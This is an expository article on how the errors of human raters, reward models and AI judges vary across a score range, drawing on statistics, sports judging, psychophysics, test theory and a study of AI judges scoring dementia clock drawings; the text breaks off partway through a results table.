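# Where in the score range graders err most: human raters, reward models and AI judges

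## Graders, scores and kinds of error

Grading means giving a piece of work a score for its quality. Teachers grade essays, referees grade scientific papers, and the companies that build language models (AI systems that generate text) grade the models' answers, both to measure how good a model is and to train it further. Every grader makes mistakes, and they may be more common in some parts of the scale than in others. For example, a grader may recognise bad work at once but fail to tell good from excellent, or may score the best and worst work consistently but be erratic about everything in between. Where the mistakes fall matters because most uses of scores depend on one part of the scale more than on the rest.

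Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" to mean any logic that scores some aspect of an AI system's performance, and distinguishes code-based, model-based and human graders. Code-based graders check fixed conditions, such as whether a program passes its tests. Where no such check exists, people or models do the grading, and the models are mostly reward models or AI judges.

### What each grader takes in and puts out

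A human rater reads the work, usually with a rubric (a written description of what each score requires), and gives a number, a category or a preference between two pieces. Human rating is slow and expensive, but it is the usual standard for checking other graders. Anthropic lists it as the gold standard and recommends calibrating model-based graders against it.

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal representation of the text into that number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula. If the two answers receive rewards r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

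P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. With a gap of two points, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change the predictions. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a reward of 4 does not mean four out of five.

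An AI judge is a language model instructed to assess answers, often with no training for the task. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes two common setups, in which the judge either picks the best of several answers or grades each answer alone against a rubric or an answer key. The judge generates its verdict as text, a process that usually involves chance, so it can give the same answer different scores on different runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines this problem.

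Reward models and AI judges overlap. *RightDiff* (2026) counts a third family, generative reward models, which learn from preference data as reward models do but write out a judgment as AI judges do. They naturally pick a winner rather than give a number. To get numbers from them, *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers to a prompt in pairs and rewards each answer according to how many others it beats.

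### Bias, noise, ordering errors and ties

In practice, a grader's error is measured against a reference score, which is the score that a study treats as correct, such as the median of a panel or an expert's label. We assume for now that the reference score equals the true quality of the work.

Bias is the average signed error for work of a given quality. A grader that gives essays worth 4 an average of 4.5 has a bias of +0.5 at that level. Noise is the scatter of scores for work of the same quality. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed by Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called bias the average of error and noise its variability. He pointed out that you can measure the noise among a group of raters by showing them all the same case and looking at the spread, without knowing the right answer, whereas measuring bias requires a reference score.

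That test does not work for reward models. A finished reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so rerunning it neither reveals its noise nor averages it out. The noise lies across answers. Two equally good answers can get different rewards because, for example, one is longer or friendlier. Under the definition above, a tendency to score longer answers higher, often called a "bias", counts as noise insofar as equally good answers differ in length, and as bias only insofar as it shifts their average score. Bias also presupposes a common scale, so the term applies to a reward model only once its rewards have been mapped onto the reference scale.

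A grader makes an ordering error when it ranks the worse of two answers above the better, an error that can be defined without a common scale. A tie occurs when two answers of different quality get the same score. If ties are broken at random, the worse answer is chosen half the time. A grader can also put every answer in the right order but misjudge how much better one is than another. Wang and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a reward, that it preserve the order of the answers and that the gaps between its scores be proportional to the gaps in quality.

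Bias and noise combine in a simple way. Let q be the true quality, s the score, and m the average score for work of quality q. The error s − q is the sum of s − m, which is noise, and m − q, which is bias. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, 2(m − q)(s − m), which averages to zero because s − m does. What remains is

average of (s − q)² at quality q = (m − q)² + variance of s at quality q,

or mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance. The equation holds separately at each level of quality, and nothing forces the two parts to be large at the same level. An invented grader on a scale of 1 to 5 shows how far apart they can lie.

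| True quality | Scores given, equally often | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noise is greatest at quality 3, and bias is greatest at quality 4. Ordering errors happen only at the bottom of the range. If the scores are independent, the grader scores an answer of quality 1 above an answer of quality 2 a quarter of the time. Ties are most common at the top, where every answer of quality 4 ties with every answer of quality 5.

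Mean squared error is a poor guide here. It is zero for excellent work, even though the grader is useless for finding excellent work. Answers of quality 3 get noisy scores but are easy to place, because they never tie with answers of quality 4 and tie with answers of quality 2 in only one pair out of six.

### Sorting by true quality or by the score given

There are two ways to sort a pile of graded work. One can put together all the answers of the same quality and ask what scores they received, as the table does, or put together all the answers with the same score and ask how good they were. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, set out this pair of views for weather forecasts. In the notation of grades, the joint distribution of quality and score splits in either direction:

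p(q, s) = p(s | q) p(q) = p(q | s) p(s).

Errors can be sorted by the quality of the answer or by the score it received. Both describe the same data, but the average quality behind a score depends on how common each quality is. Suppose the grader in the table meets nine answers of quality 4 for every answer of quality 5. All ten receive a 5, and their average quality is 4.1. The grader makes no error on the answer of quality 5, but a score of 5 overstates quality by 0.9 points on average.

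The same thing happens to a grader with no bias at any level and equal noise at every level. Let quality q follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), let the noise e follow another, independent of q, and let the score be s = q + e. Work of true quality 2 gets an average score of 2, because the noise averages zero. Now take the work that scored 2. Here q + e = 2, and since q and e have the same distribution, neither has a claim to the larger share of the total. Each contributes 1 on average. Hence

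E[q | s] = s/2,

where E[q | s] stands for the average quality of work with score s. Work that scored 2 has an average quality of 1, and only about 8% of it is really as good as 2. High scores come partly from good work and partly from good luck.

Where the error is largest depends on how the answers are grouped. The mean squared error is 1 at every level of quality, but when answers are grouped by score s, it is s²/4 + 1/2, which is 0.5 at a score of 0, 1.5 at 2 and 2.75 at 3. It is therefore true both that this grader errs equally at all levels of quality and that it errs most at extreme scores. Anyone who keeps the highest-scoring answer is exposed to the larger error at the extremes.

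Psychological testing has a general version of the formula. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* (Schmukle, 2025) gives the estimated true score as the mean plus the reliability times the observed score's deviation from the mean. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, which is one half in the example above. On a test with a mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.5, an observed score of 70 gives an estimated true score of 60.

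Halving every score corrects the error for someone reading the scores, because work with a halved score of 1 has an average quality of 1. But work of quality 2 now gets an average score of 1, so the grader underrates excellent work and, by symmetry, overrates poor work. No noisy grader can be right on average both when work is sorted by score and when it is sorted by quality. If one were, the average of s × q, where s is the score and q is the quality, would equal both the average of s² and the average of q², so the mean squared error would be zero.

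Researchers who sorted people's probability judgments by the objective probability found people too cautious, while those who sorted them by the stated probability found people overconfident. Erev and colleagues (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that the same data can yield both results. Likewise, a claim that a grader "overrates good work" is incomplete unless we know how the work was sorted.

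### Uncertain references and misleading averages

The discussion so far has treated true quality as known, but for an essay or a chatbot's answer the reference score comes from people, who disagree with one another and are inconsistent themselves. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) models a label as the annotator's settled view of the item plus a random error that would differ on another day. Averaging many labels recovers the group's average view. But if each annotator labels each item only once, nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from disagreement between annotators and how much from their own inconsistency. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), which uses a human consensus score as its reference, acknowledges that having a single reference score per essay similarly makes it hard to separate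 a model's error from legitimate disagreement.

Errors in the reference labels can make a grader look better or worse than it is. If a person mislabels 10% of answers as right or wrong, an AI judge that never errs will agree with that person 90% of the time, while a judge that copies all the person's mistakes will agree 100% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that error rates computed this way measure agreement with the annotator rather than correctness. The paper gives a correction for cases where the human error rates are known, but it assumes that the judge's verdict and the human label are independent given whether the answer is actually right. Models that learn from human judgments may well violate that assumption.

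Noise in the reference can also create a pattern along the scale where none exists. The unbiased grader from earlier gives a score s = q + e. A rater supplies the reference r = q + u, where u is the rater's own noise, again standard normal and independent. Work with a reference score of 2 has an average quality of 1, so the grader gives it an average of 1. The grader then appears to underrate the best work by half, although its bias is zero. Averaging four independent raters of this kind would reduce the gap, and the grader would average 1.6 where the reference is 2. The same effect can occur outside grading. In *Regression to the mean can explain saturation of geomagnetic storms*, Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues (2026) attribute an apparent ceiling on the Earth's response to strong solar wind to random error in measuring the wind. Noise in the reference may likewise explain part of any reported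 tendency to mark down top work.

Summary figures can hide errors at levels with few answers, because they weight each level by the number of answers in it. Suppose a grader scores 1,000 answers, of which 20 are excellent and 200 are good, and its only error is to mark the excellent ones as good. It agrees with the reference on 98% of answers, but someone looking for an excellent answer who picks at random from the 220 marked good, the highest mark it gave, has a one in eleven chance of finding one.

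Average bias can mislead even more, because errors of opposite sign cancel. A grader that adds a point to all poor work and takes a point off all excellent work has an average bias of zero if the two are equally common. Its errors would look like noise when pooled over the whole scale, although they are predictable at each level. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven across the test set, and allows for separate error rates in different regions of the set.

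### What the scores are for

How much harm an error does depends on how the scores are used. If a school used the grader in the table and passed all work with a score of 3 or more, noise in the middle of the range would make it wrongly fail a third of the essays of quality 3, but it would make no other mistakes. Bias would mislead a laboratory that compared language models by their average scores. An improvement from quality 3 to quality 4 would look twice as large as it is, and one from 4 to 5 would not show up. Training with this grader would not improve a weak model whose answers are all of quality 1 or 2, because the grader's scores for those two levels have identical distributions.

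Where graders err most therefore depends on the kind of error, whether position in the range is measured by true quality or by the score given, and what the scores are used for.

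## Why human raters disagree most about middling work

When several people rate the same work on a fixed scale, they usually disagree most about work that ends up in the middle. This is partly arithmetic, because a scale leaves less room for disagreement near its ends. The rest depends on what the raters are judging, and in at least one well-documented case the pattern is reversed.

### How much room the scale leaves

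If a group of raters scores an essay from 1 to 5 and the average is 4.9, nearly all of them must have given it a 5. If the average is 3, they may all have given it a 3, or half may have given it a 1 and the other half a 5.

The limit is easy to derive for any scale that runs from L to U. Every rating r lies between the two ends, so the product (r − L)(U − r) is never negative. For ratings with mean x, the average of this product over all the raters works out at (x − L)(U − x) minus the variance. Since that average cannot be negative either,

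variance ≤ (x − L)(U − x).

The standard deviation reaches its maximum for a given mean only when every rater picks one end of the scale or the other. On a 1-to-5 scale, that maximum is 2 at a mean of 3, but only 1.32 at a mean of 4.5 and 0.62 at a mean of 4.9. With forty raters, reaching 0.62 requires thirty-nine to give a 5 and one to give a 1.

The bound says how far raters could disagree, not how far they do. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics*, give a simple rule for the actual spread. Their field studies how people rate the quality of services such as phone calls and video streams, and they write SOS for the standard deviation of the opinion scores. The rule is that the variance is the same fraction, a, of its maximum at every mean. On a five-point scale this gives

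SOS² = a(−x² + 6x − 5).

With a = 0.25, the standard deviation is 1.0 at a mean of 3 and 0.66 at a mean of 4.5. The value of a depends on the service and the test conditions, and researchers estimate it by fitting the curve to people's ratings. In a speech-quality example from Hoßfeld and colleagues, a is about 0.12, giving a standard deviation of 0.70 at a mean of 3. On a yes/no scale, a is always 1 because every answer is at one end or the other. Converting ratings arithmetically from one scale to another does not change a, but asking people to use a different scale may change it.

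The formula peaks in the middle for any value of a, so we can use an estimate of a to measure the peak's height but not to test whether there is a peak. Only how closely the formula fits the data can count as evidence for the pattern.

The rule also sorts work by its average score, which comes from the same ratings whose spread we want to explain. A film that half the audience loves and half hates averages 3, as does a film that everyone finds so-so. So some of the disagreement about work with middling averages comes from work that nobody considers middling.

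The ends of a scale can also hide disagreement. Imagine raters whose private impressions of a piece scatter around its true quality with a standard deviation of 1, however good it is, and who write down the nearest whole mark from 1 to 5. Their marks for work of quality 3 have a standard deviation of 1.01. For work of quality 5 the figure is only 0.63, because a rater who thinks the work deserves a 6 has to write 5. The average mark for that work is about 4.6, so the marks underrate excellent work even though the impressions behind them have no bias. (A reluctance to use extreme marks, which researchers call central tendency, would lower the average further.)

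These raters agree more about excellent work than about middling work, but they don't perceive its quality any more accurately, and they are slightly worse at ranking it. If we compare one mark for each of two pieces and break ties at random, the worse piece ranks higher 28% of the time when the qualities are 5 and 4, and 26% of the time when they are 4 and 3.

### Judges at sports competitions

In some sports, a panel of judges marks every performance, which produces a lot of data on disagreement. *Judging the Judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) analysed about 713,000 marks for 81,000 performances in artistic swimming, diving, dressage, figure skating, freestyle skiing, freestyle snowboard, gymnastics and ski jumping. The marks came from international competitions between 2013 and 2017, with three to nine judges per panel. The analysis covers marks for execution and artistry but not difficulty.

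Since nobody knows the true quality of a performance, Heiniger and Mercier used the median of the panel's marks as the reference score. They subtracted it from each judge's mark, grouped the performances by their median, and calculated the standard deviation of the differences in each group. Then they fitted a quadratic curve relating the standard deviation to the quality of the performance. The curve's r², the share of the variation in those standard deviations that it accounts for, ranged from 0.24 in freestyle dressage to 0.98 in artistic gymnastics. A high r² means that the typical size of the disagreement follows a smooth curve, not that a particular judge's error can be predicted.

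In every sport except dressage, judges disagreed most about mediocre performances and agreed more as performances approached perfection. The sports differed at the bottom of the scale. When divers hit the water badly, snowboarders fell or trampolinists landed outside the trampoline, judges gave very low marks and largely agreed about them, so disagreement in these sports fell towards both ends of the scale. Gymnasts and artistic swimmers hardly ever scored in the lower half of the scale, and their judges disagreed about as much over the weakest performances they saw as over any others.

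Aerials, a form of freestyle skiing in which athletes perform somersaults off a ramp, shows both patterns of disagreement within one sport. Where separate marks were available for air, form and landing, the landing marks covered the whole scale because skiers often fall, and judges disagreed most about middling landings. Low marks for air and form are rare, and the curves for those two looked like the ones from gymnastics. It may therefore be impossible to tell whether raters agree about terrible work from scores that include hardly any of it.

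Heiniger and Mercier point out that an outstanding routine contains few errors to deduct and an atrocious one contains fewer components to evaluate, so judges have fewer opportunities to differ at either extreme. A small calculation shows how this could work in the upper part of the scale. Suppose that each judge independently has an 80% chance of spotting each fault and deducts 0.1 points for each one spotted. The standard deviation of their marks will be 0.09 for a routine with five faults and 0.18 for a routine with twenty. The variance is proportional to the number of faults, so it should fall in a straight line as the mark rises.

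Something close to that happens in artistic gymnastics. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018), studied gymnastics alone and found that the variance of the judges' errors falls almost linearly as the median mark rises, although it does not reach zero for the best performances. This fits the explanation, but other mechanisms could produce a similar decline. The variance bound is unlikely to be the main cause, because it is loose over most of the range. On gymnastics' scale of 0 to 10, marks with a mean of 8 could have a standard deviation of 4, which is far more than the marks of any competent panel vary.

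Mercier and Heiniger used the pattern to assess the judges. They divided each error by the typical error for performances of that standard, so a judge who gives 9.9 to a vault worth 9.6 gets a worse assessment than one who gives 5.3 to a parallel-bars routine worth 5.0. Smaller errors do not necessarily make competitors easier to rank, because ranking depends on the size of the errors relative to the gaps between competitors, and both can shrink together. Judges are more accurate on the vault than on the pommel horse, for example, but Mercier and Heiniger note that vaulters are no easier to rank, since many of them perform the same jumps about equally well.

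Dressage, in which riders guide their horses through a set series of movements, is the exception, because judges agree most about average performances. They disagree more towards the lower end of the scores actually given, much as in gymnastics, but also as performances get better. Heiniger and Mercier found this at every level of competition in their data and for every judging position around the arena. In freestyle events, which riders perform to music, the effect was weaker, and for a few exceptional rides the disagreement shrank again. The researchers suspect that this last drop is a mathematical truism, because if the median mark is nearly perfect, at least half of the marks must lie between it and the maximum.

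The simplest explanation, in their view, is that dressage judges do not agree on what makes a performance better than average. The guidelines may be too vague or subjective, or judges may find them hard to apply or be unwilling to. The company Global Dressage Analytics saw the same pattern in the marks for individual movements, where judges do not agree on what a 9.0 pirouette looks like, and such disagreements add up over a whole test. If this is right, raters need a shared standard of excellence to agree about the best work, and they should agree less about it where they have no list of faults to deduct, as when referees assess scientific papers.

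All these results measure agreement among judges, not their accuracy. With the panel's median as the reference, judges are too harsh about as often as they are too generous, whatever the quality of the performance, so the method cannot detect a bias that the panel shares. Mercier and Heiniger cite one study in which figure-skating judges overrated athletes with a good reputation, and another in which gymnastics judges who could see their colleagues' marks adjusted their own towards them. Both biases would tend to make a panel look more reliable than it is. Famous athletes are presumably common among the top performers, so a panel could agree closely on marks that are all too high. Using the median also makes small panels look more accurate, because when three judges mark a performance, one of their marks is the median and so has an error of zero.

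### The bow effect

Experiments with known right answers can separate error from disagreement. In an absolute identification task, the experimenter takes a set of items that differ in only one respect, such as tones of different loudness, and numbers them in order. The participant then gets the items one at a time, in random order, and must identify each by its number. As in rating on a scale, the participant must turn an impression into a number without having the other items to compare.

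In absolute identification, people start to make mistakes once the set has more than about five items, even when they can easily tell any two neighbouring items apart. They are also faster and more accurate with items near the ends of the range than with those in the middle. In *Stimulus Probability Effects in Absolute Identification*, Kent and Lamberts (2016) describe this as the most ubiquitous finding in the field. Psychologists call it the bow effect, after the shape of the curve that plots accuracy or response time against position in the set.

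In an experiment reported in *Stimulus-specific learning* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2011), twelve people identified eight tones with volumes from 79 to 100 decibels. They named tones 2 and 7 correctly 46% of the time, but the two middle tones, 4 and 5, only 33%. Correct answers took an average of 1.25 seconds for tones 2 and 7 and 1.37 seconds for the middle pair. The comparison leaves out tones 1 and 8, which have an advantage because a participant can miss them in only one direction.

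Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) review the evidence in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* and conclude that that advantage is a major factor in the bow effect, since the effect shrinks greatly when researchers correct for it. A participant who badly underestimates the quietest tone still calls it number 1, just as the imaginary raters had to write 5 when they meant 6.

That does not seem to be the whole explanation. Researchers can also measure how well people distinguish each item from its neighbour, using a statistic called d′, which is the distance between the impressions that two items make, in units of their scatter. In several experiments, d′ was also lower in the middle of the range. A preference for certain answers cannot explain the effect on its own either, because the effect appears even when participants use the end numbers no more often than the central ones.

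There are several competing explanations for the rest. In some, people measure from the two ends of the range. If someone judges a tone by counting steps from the nearest end, and each step adds a little error, the error is largest in the middle, where the count is longest. Another theory holds that attention covers a band that moves over the range, and that people perceive tones within the band more sharply. This produces a bow only if the band spends more time near the ends, and Stewart and colleagues object that the theory doesn't explain why it would.

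A third family of theories assumes that people compare each item with their memories of all the others. Items at the ends have fewer similar neighbours, so people confuse them less often. In their basic form, these theories predict a large advantage for the outermost items and roughly equal performance elsewhere, whereas real curves bend gradually. They also need extra assumptions to predict the bow in d′. In Stewart and colleagues' model, people judge how far each item differs from the previous one and work out the answer from the feedback they have just received, without using lasting memories of the items. The model reproduces the bow, along with the tendency of answers to drift towards the previous item, which most competing models cannot fully explain. Unlike some of those models, it does not account for response times.

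The bow depends on the set, not on any fixed property of the items. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified two items almost perfectly when those were the only items in the set, but did much worse when the same two were in the middle of a larger set. Once people can easily tell neighbouring items apart, moving the items further apart improves accuracy only slightly. If grading works the same way, an essay would be easier to place when it is the best in the pile than when several others are better.

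Familiarity can weaken the effect. Dodds and colleagues also tested people on eight horizontal distances between two small squares, after extra practice with the two middle distances. The bow flattened, and participants got 48% right both for the middle distances (items 4 and 5) and for items 2 and 7. In a second experiment, people again saw the middle distances first, but every distance had appeared equally often by the final test. Accuracy was again lower in the middle, at 31% against 44% for items 2 and 7. The flattening in the first experiment therefore apparently came from the additional exposure rather than from seeing the middle distances first. Extra practice with the two middle tones brought no such benefit, which suggests that some kinds of judgment are harder to train.

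Kent and Lamberts varied how often each of ten distances appeared over 3,000 trials per person. Two participants saw the middle distances up to five times as often as the end ones. The bow in accuracy largely flattened for one and reversed for the other, so that the middle items were mostly easier. Both were still quicker with the end items, by an average of 199 milliseconds, compared with 375 in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. For two others, who saw the end distances most often, the difference was 1,006 milliseconds. These figures are rough because each condition had only two people, but their direction agrees with the results of Dodds and colleagues.

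The bow effect can also disappear when the range has no ends. Kent and Lamberts cite a 1981 experiment with tones constructed to seem circular, so that each sounds higher than the one before and the first sounds higher than the last. The researchers found no bow effect.

It is unclear how far these experiments apply to grading. Essays differ in many respects at once, and graders rarely learn whether a mark was right. Graders also usually see far more middling work than excellent work. If exposure helps them as it helped the participants, it should improve their judgment of middling work and leave them least practised at judging the best. Still, the experiments show that a disadvantage in the middle can come from the judging itself, without any dispute about what counts as good.

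### The same errors in different units

The errors so far have been measured in points on the rating scale, and using a different unit can reverse the pattern. Test theory gives the clearest example. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores that one person would get on many equivalent tests. Textbooks often give a single figure for a whole test, but Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, warns that this figure is an average and that the error probably varies along the scale.

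Consider a test of n questions, each either right or wrong. If a person has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, and the answers are independent, the number of correct answers has a variance of np(1 − p). We do not know p, but we can estimate it as x/n, where x is the person's score. After a small correction for using an estimate, the standard error is

√(x(n − x)/(n − 1)).

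Lee (2005), in *A Multinomial Error Model for Tests with Polytomous Items*, attributes this formula to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who published it in the 1950s. On a 100-question test, the error is 5.0 points at a score of 50 and 2.2 points at a score of 95. The formula does not depend on the content of the questions. Lord (1956), in *Do Tests of the Same Length Have the Same Standard Error*, observed that, under reasonable restrictions, one can calculate the standard errors before writing the test.

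Real tests follow the same pattern. Feldt, Steffen and Gupta (1985), in *A comparison of five methods for estimating the standard error of measurement*, found that all five methods put the largest error near the middle of the score range, and that error dropped sharply near the extremes. According to Harvill, the largest error was often more than twice the smallest, and the result held for three tests and two school grades. He adds that the five methods are variations on one idea, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

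Ability can also be measured in log-odds instead of points. If all the questions are equally difficult, a person who answers a share p of them correctly has an ability of ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 for someone who gets half right and 2.94 for someone who gets 95% right. Log-odds are the natural unit of the Rasch model, a standard model in testing, and differences between a reward model's rewards have the same unit.

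To convert the error, we multiply it by the slope of the conversion. The error in p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and ability rises by 1/(p(1 − p)) for each unit of p. The standard error of ability is therefore approximately

1/√(np(1 − p)).

On the same 100-question test, the standard error of ability is 0.20 for the person with 50 correct answers and 0.46 for the person with 95. It is smallest in the middle of the range, where the standard error in points is largest. *Standard Errors and Reliabilities* (2007), a note in the journal *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, compares the two formulas and describes each error as roughly the reciprocal of the other. At a perfect score, the standard error in points is zero, because everyone with p = 1 gets full marks every time. The standard error of ability is infinite there, because a perfect score sets no upper limit on how able the person is.

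| Correct answers out of 100 | Error in points | Ability in log-odds | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 95 | 2.2 | 2.94 | 0.46 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 4.60 | 1.01 |

Woodruff, Traynor and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Computing Scale Score Conditional Standard Errors*, studied the ACT, an American college admissions test that converts the number of correct answers into a reported score. The slope rule applies there too, so the error on the reported scale is large wherever the conversion is steep, and different conversions can produce different patterns of error.

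Changing the unit doesn't affect who beats whom, as long as higher scores stay higher, but it does affect which pairs of people we regard as equally far apart. Suppose two people's abilities differ by 0.5 in log-odds, and they take a test of 100 questions. If the weaker one has a 50% chance on each question, their expected scores are 50 and 62, and the stronger person scores higher about 96% of the time. If the weaker one has a 95% chance on each question, their expected scores are 95 and 96.9, and the stronger person comes out ahead only about 75% of the time, with ties broken at random. The second pair hardly differ in points, but they differ in ability as much as the first pair do, so by that measure the test is much worse at ranking the best people.

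The same ambiguity affects ratings of essays or answers. If the step from 4 to 5 covers three times as much quality as the step from 3 to 4, a standard deviation of 0.66 points near the top represents more uncertainty about quality than one of 1.0 in the middle. A test comes with a model that links points to ability, which researchers can check against people's answers, but a rating scale alone doesn't show how much quality separates two marks. Raters whose scores agree more closely at the top therefore may not know the quality of the best work more precisely.

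## Scores pulled towards the middle of the scale

Human raters disagree most about middling work, but compression is an error that grows towards both ends of the scale. A grader who compresses gives scores that lie too close to the middle, overrating poor work and underrating excellent work. The simplest description mixes the quality of the work, q, with the average quality that the grader expects, m:

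r = wq + (1 − w)m.

Here r is the average score for work of quality q, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how closely the score follows quality. With w = 0.8 and m = 3, work worth 5 gets 4.6, work worth 1 gets 1.4, and work worth 3 gets 3. The bias is −(1 − w)(q − m), so it is zero for average work and its size grows in proportion to the distance from average.

### Why an uncertain grader should hedge

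A grader who cannot judge quality perfectly and wants to keep squared errors small should pull scores towards the middle of the scale, so compression does not necessarily come from timidity.

After reading an essay, such a grader has a range of possible values for its quality in mind. Let μ be the average of those values. If the grader writes down r, the expected squared error is

(r − μ)² + the variance of the possible values.

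The second term doesn't depend on r, so the best score is μ. To find μ, assume that the grader's impression is x = q + e, where q is normally distributed around m with variance V, and e is independent normal noise with variance N. Then

μ = wx + (1 − w)m, with w = V/(V + N).

The impression x averages out to q over many essays of quality q, which gives the formula at the start of this section. The weight w is the reliability of the impressions, and it equals 0.8 when the variance of quality is four times the variance of the noise. The scores in the first section were halved because w = 0.5 and m = 0.

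Hedging lowers the average error but raises it at the extremes. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. A grader who reports the impression unchanged has a mean squared error of 0.25 at every level of quality. With w = 0.8, the variance of the scores at each level drops to 0.16, but the squared bias adds 0.04(q − m)², so the error averages 0.20 over all the work. The error is still larger than 0.25 for work more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, which is about 13% of the work and includes all of the very best.

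Scores pulled towards the middle also look more consistent than the impressions behind them. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for to consistently capture Bayesian cue combination in continuous response data* warns perception researchers that this extra consistency does not come from sharper senses.

Compression alone doesn't change the order in which a grader ranks work. It shrinks the noise in the same proportion as the gaps between scores, so a grader with w = 0.8 ranks essays exactly as well as one who reports raw impressions. But rounding the compressed scores can create ties. On a scale of whole marks from 1 to 5, a noiseless grader with w = 0.8 and m = 3 shows no compression, because 4.6 rounds to 5. With w = 0.7, work worth 5 scores 4.4 and work worth 4 scores 3.7, so both get a 4.

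### Central tendency, severity and restriction of range

Karl von Vierordt found in 1868 that people perceive the short durations in a series as longer than they are and the long ones as shorter (cited in Mamassian, 2015, *Bayesian Accounts of the Central Tendency of Judgment*). Hollingworth (1910), in *Central Tendency of Judgment*, gave this effect its name. The pull is towards the centre of the items that people are judging. *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, by Xiang, Graeber and colleagues, gives a Bayesian account much like the derivation above and relates the strength of the pull to how confident people are. Confidence is useful because researchers usually cannot measure the noise in someone's perception, and a theory that lets them choose w freely could fit almost any result.

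Igor Douven extended the Bayesian explanation to questionnaires in *A Bayesian perspective on Likert scales and central tendency* (2018). On this account, raters assign a probability to each point on the scale and then report a single estimate. At the top or bottom of the scale, the other possible scores are all on one side, so averaging moves the estimate towards the middle. Suppose a rater thinks an essay has a 55% chance of deserving a 5, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 15% chance of a 3. The average is 4.4, so a rater who reports the mark nearest the average would give a 4, while one who wants to be exactly right as often as possible would give a 5. Whether raters choose a mark closer to the middle therefore depends partly on which errors they are trying to avoid.

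Central tendency is the clustering of ratings around the midpoint of the scale. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on rating errors and found that textbooks described central tendency as an unwillingness to make extreme judgments. The research articles rarely used the term. Several measured restriction of range instead, which is clustering around any point on the scale, and Saal and colleagues warn against treating the two as synonyms. Severity is a tendency to score everything too low, and leniency is a tendency to score everything too high. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, notes that researchers generally consider severity or leniency the most pervasive and harmful of these effects.

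In the formula, severity subtracts the same amount from every score. Restriction of range means w is below 1, and it counts as central tendency only if m is at the midpoint. A grader who pulls scores towards a low m also looks severe. With w = 0.8 and m = 2, work worth 1 gets 1.2 and work worth 5 gets 4.4. If the work is spread evenly over the scale, the average score is 0.2 points too low, but the average alone doesn't show that the grader takes 0.6 points off the best work and adds 0.2 to the worst.

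Some apparent compression comes from how researchers set up the scale. In her master's thesis, *The Effects of Exposure Time on the Error of Central Tendency*, Mullally (1967) concluded that the construction of the stimulus and response scales seemed to account for most of the effect in her data.

### GPT-5 and the clock drawings

One of the most detailed measurements of compression in AI judges uses a test that doctors often give when they suspect dementia, in which the patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. A drawing that nobody could recognise as a clock scores 0 and an accurate one scores 5. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave such drawings to four AI judges: GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each judge received the drawing and a short description of the six score levels, and returned only a score.

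The drawings came from a national study of older Americans. Zhang and colleagues picked 597 of them, 100 at each level from 1 to 5 and all 97 zeros in their test data, so that even rare scores had enough drawings for separate error rates. For comparison, they trained several image classifiers on other drawings from the same study. The best was a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

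GPT-5 did well on the usual summary measures. Its average absolute error was 0.67 points, compared with 0.52 for the transformer, and its scores were within one point of the human score 92% of the time, compared with 91% for the transformer. The other three judges had average errors of 0.75 to 0.87 points.

GPT-5 tended to score drawings at both ends of the scale too close to the middle. It scored 57 of the 97 zeros as 1 and got only 35% of them right. Of the 100 fives, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5. Errors on drawings worth 2 or 3 were smaller and more evenly split between too high and too low. Gemini scored only three of the 100 fives as 5. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern in GPT-5's scores for 386 drawings from a Thai clinical population.

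They then tested two explanations. The first was that GPT-5 lacked examples of what a 0 or a 5 looks like, so they put 30 scored drawings in the prompt, five for each level. The second was that medical language made the model avoid extreme scores, so they rewrote the prompt as a generic image-quality task.

| Instructions to GPT-5 | Average error | Zeros scored 0 | Fives scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
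| Description of the levels | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| The same, with 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
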